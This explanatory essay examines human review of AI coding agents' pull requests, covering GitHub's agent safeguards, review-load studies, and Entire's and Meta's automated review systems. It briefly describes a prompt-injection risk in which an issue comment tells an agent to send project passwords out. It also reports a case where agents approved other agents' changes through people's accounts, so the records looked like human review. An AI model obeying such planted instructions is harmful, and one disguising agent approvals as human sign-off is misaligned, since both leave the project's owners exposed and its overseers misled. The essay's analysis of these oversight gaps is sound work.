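In a small project, merging may not involve a second person. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) sampled 2,019 pull requests from developers using AI agents and found that the author had merged 95% of them. In 90% of cases no other account had approved the change, and the median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. Many of these merges show only that the author was satisfied, whereas a merge in dotnet/runtime usually follows days of comments from other engineers.

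## Human review and approval of agent-written code

When the coding agent finishes a draft pull request, a person decides whether to let the project's automated workflows run on the new code and whether to merge it. Dohmke's launch post for GitHub listed four default restrictions on the agent, two of which concern these decisions.

### The coding agent's safeguards

| Default in May 2025 | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
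|---|---|---|
| The agent can push only to branches it created | The agent overwrites the main code or a colleague's branch | Someone merges a bad change |
| The agent can reach only trusted internet addresses, on a list the team can edit | The agent sends code or passwords to an unknown server | The list blocks software the project needs, as in dotnet/runtime |
| GitHub Actions workflows run only after a person approves them | Unchecked code runs where the project is built and deployed | The person approves without looking |
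| The developer who requested the pull request can't approve it | One person delegates a change and also signs it off | The repository doesn't require anyone's approval |

The internet restriction matters most in public repositories, where strangers can comment on issues. A stranger might post a comment telling the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and a model can't always distinguish such a comment from a genuine instruction.

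The agent already runs tests on its own temporary machine. Workflow approval covers the project's own automation, which may have access to the passwords needed to release the software. Before approving a run, a developer mainly has to check that the agent hasn't changed the build scripts or added code that could copy those passwords. This may take only a quick look at a few files. Before merging, someone also has to decide whether the library should charge a fee on the due date.

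The effect of the rule against approving one's own request depends on the repository's settings. If the library's repository requires one approval, the developer who assigned the late-fee issue needs a colleague to approve the fix. Otherwise, the developer can merge it alone. GitHub's 2025 article *Code review in the age of AI* claims that the original merge button "refused to light up without at least one thumbs up" from another developer. Today, developers in many projects often merge their own AI-assisted changes without anyone else's approval.

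Users with permission can also bypass a repository's rules, including a review requirement, through a merging interface that GitHub (2026) made generally available on 1 October. The interface is meant for automated programs, so a team that gives a program this permission makes its review rule optional for that program.

Even a strict approval rule only compares the author's account with the approver's. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of one financial technology start-up, describes 57 merges in which an agent built the change and an agent submitted the approval. Both acted through people's accounts, so the record appears to show one person checking another's work.

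### Delegating and verifying

Dohmke's essay *Developers, Reinvented*, published in August 2025, draws on interviews with 22 developers who already used AI tools heavily. He describes their work as shifting from writing code to delegating tasks to agents and verifying the results. Conffab's *Developers, Reinvented* (2025), a short commentary on the essay, calls it useful but objects that the sample was very small and came from the tools' keenest users. It also notes that Dohmke, as GitHub's chief executive, had a large stake in developers using AI.

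Interviews like these can show how committed users say they work, but they are weak evidence of how carefully most developers check an agent's code, especially when a manager is waiting for it.

GitHub's merge-button article similarly argues for verification, and holds the developer who presses "Merge" accountable for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it. In GitHub's interviews, reviewers examined model-written changes as closely as changes from colleagues. But reviewers can only keep this up if they have enough time for each change.

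### Whether reviewers have kept up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull request volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

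The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

These percentages don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. If they use the same baseline as the volume figure, people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, though a smaller share of the total, and the number that went through with no human review rose about ninefold.

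So far there is little sign that quality suffered. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss bugs nobody had noticed yet and code that had become harder to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

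Meta has seen the same pressure on a larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change landed by a person contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier. Developers also produced 51% more changes a month, mostly because of agents. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer was producing about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

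A company can tell its employees to review more, but an open-source project relies on whoever has time. Apache DataFusion, a free engine for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that most of the new ones almost certainly came from short prompts to coding agents, with little human checking. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Because of the extra test runs, jobs waited more than seven hours to start on some days.

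The project responded by limiting contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. It also began rejecting work from unsupervised agents and moved test runs onto the contributors' own GitHub allowance. This fixed the wait for tests, but the backlog was still growing in December. Lamb points out the underlying problem: opening a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing one.

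### How often people review agents' pull requests

Published figures for human review of Copilot's merged pull requests mostly measure something narrower than review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 49 of them by hand and found human involvement in 29, or 59%. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 72%. The study counted a pull request only if it showed a feedback loop or a reviewer added commits, which would exclude a reviewer who read every line and approved the change unaltered.

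Across all the agents in that study, the share was 15%. Copilot's share may be higher partly because Copilot, unlike Codex, opens drafts before anyone has checked the work.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, counting any recorded review, whether or not the pull request was merged. Of 33,596 pull requests by various agents, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%. The repositories differ a great deal, however. In those with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

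Reviews in those repositories still differed in content, with about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests giving instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues also warn against treating review records as a measure of oversight, because a developer may have checked the code in an editor before opening the pull request.

Open-source projects seem to be getting more cautious. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in May 2025, 34% of repositories that received pull requests from agents merged all of them without review. By February 2026, this had fallen to 13%. The company that He and colleagues studied moved toward less review, but it started with people reviewing nearly everything.

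### From pull requests to Trails

After leaving GitHub, Dohmke became much more critical of the pull request. In *Hello Entire World* (Dohmke, February 2026), he wrote that pull requests "simply do not scale for large monorepos" (single repositories that hold many projects). Entire's first product added Checkpoints, which save the agent session behind each commit, but it did not replace pull requests.

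A checkpoint contains the prompts, the agent's replies, the files it touched and the tools it used. Entire's software stores the checkpoint on a separate branch of the same repository and links it to the commit. For the late-fee fix, a reviewer could open the checkpoint and see that the agent never searched the code for reminder emails, which they couldn't tell from the finished change alone.

By July, Dohmke (2026), in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom*, was calling session logs "the most important artifact in software development". He presented this as a hypothesis. He also claimed, without giving measurements, that the logs make reviews far faster. They probably do help when a reviewer wants to know why a line changed. But a long session can take longer to read than the code it produced, so many reviewers will want a model to summarize it.

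Checkpoints also create a privacy risk, because anyone who can read the repository can read the prompts. *Entire öffnet Forge* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Entire removes passwords and other secrets before saving a session, but describes this as only a safety net. If the repository is public, anyone can read the secrets that Entire fails to remove.

On 26 October, Entire began hosting code itself and introduced Trails as its replacement for the pull request. Dohmke argued that when coding agents and review agents comment on each other's work, the discussion becomes a log that only agents read. A Trail puts scores at the top instead. Each time someone pushes new code, several review agents independently score it, explain their scores and list problems by severity. A team can block merging until the agents' findings are resolved, the tests pass and a person has approved the change.

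Entire's home page, *The Git forge for agents*, shows a sample Trail marked as ready to merge. The right-hand column below applies each item to the library's late fee.

| Item | Sample value | Likely question for the late-fee fix |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 7% | Could the change break the lending program? |
| Intent drift | 3% | Does the change depart from the request? |
| Slop | Low | Is there careless or needless code? |
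| Test coverage | 84% | How much of the code do the tests run? |
| Findings | None blocking | Are there serious problems left to resolve? |
| Checks | 5 of 5 passed | Did the automated checks succeed? |
| Approval | Daniel Adams | Has a named person accepted the change? |

The library's fix could do well on every item and still leave the reminder emails wrong. Intent drift would be low because correcting only the fee calculation is the change requested in the issue. Tests can run a line of code without checking that its result is right. A review agent might notice the same faulty comparison in the email file, and using several agents improves the odds. But according to Cornelißen, Entire's review agents run on two products, Claude Code and Codex, so they may share some blind spots.

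A risk score of 7% is useful only if about 7% of changes with that score cause trouble. Trails launched too recently for anyone to have learned much about whether its scores are accurate in this way. The approval shows that Adams accepted responsibility, but not whether Adams read the whole change or only the scores.

Entire uses a score called "Human Review Required" in many of its own repositories, through which agents advise whether a person needs to look closely at a change. If the agents wrongly rate a change as routine, the person who could have caught the mistake may never read it.

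### Whether someone should read every line

Bishop (2026) reports in *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents* that Entire wants developers to be able to merge code without reading every line. Meta goes further and merges some changes with no human review. Its system, RADAR, sorts changes by who or what wrote them and excludes sensitive areas. A model trained to predict production incidents then estimates the risk. Only the safest 20% of changes from most automated sources can continue, while the default for changes written by people is the safest 5%.

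A language model then reads the code. Its confidence must be at least 8 out of 10, and it must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding a test. Further automated checks follow. A source of automated changes can lose its eligibility if one of its changes caused an incident in the past 60 days.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that they were reverted at one-third the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer problems no matter who reviews them. The figures support automatic merging for those kinds of changes, but don't show that RADAR would match a careful human reviewer on a new feature.

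Other evidence on AI reviewers is less encouraging. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Copilot's automated review did not significantly improve the rate at which two Claude models repaired 24 defective pull requests. On five pull requests without defects, each model made unnecessary edits after Copilot's comments in 12 of 15 runs. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that people merged 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by humans. The gap may partly reflect which pull requests people thought were worth reviewing.

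Lamb's objection would apply even to a much better AI reviewer. Agents often write correct code that solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than its cause. At DataFusion, several contributors had patched unusual database queries one at a time, and each patch introduced new bugs. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began work on a general design. Someone scoring each patch separately could easily have missed the need for that design.

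Review also teaches people how a program works. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) argues that teams use reviews to share knowledge and train junior engineers, and notes that Meta's researchers acknowledge automation could weaken both. Henley raised a similar concern about Workspace. If a team stops reading its code, it may save time for months but then have to fix something nobody understands.

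Entire is one of several companies automating this work. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes a set of agents that Anthropic released in November to review pull requests on GitHub. The same month, the software company Dash0 introduced a tool that approves pull requests if they meet a team's rules, according to Dash0's *AutoMerge approves your pull requests*. The tool starts in a trial mode, where it only comments with the decision it would have made, so a team can compare its decisions with human reviewers' before relying on it.

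Other developers use agents heavily but keep the final decision. In *The Agent That Never Merges*, Hutchison (2026) describes a system that sorts issues, plans changes and writes code overnight, then leaves the pull requests for a person. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) uses agents to sort incoming pull requests, but argues that the slow step is now "a person being confident the change is right".

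Dohmke had a commercial interest in both his positions. At GitHub he was selling an agent whose work went through GitHub's pull requests, and from June 2025 each call the agent made to a model used up part of the customer's paid allowance. Entire hosts code for free during its preview and charges for the tokens (units of text) that its review agents use, so it earns more when customers automate more of their reviewing. The evidence from Meta, DataFusion and He and colleagues supports his claim that reviewers are overloaded, but it doesn't show that the pull request is the cause, and Trails can run on top of an ordinary GitHub pull request.

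The number of lines is also a poor guide to how much human attention a change needs. One example on Entire's home page adds 832 lines and deletes 41,678. An automated search for code that still depends on the deleted lines would be more useful than having a reviewer read them all. The library's fix deletes a single character, but someone still has to know whether the library meant to charge that fee.
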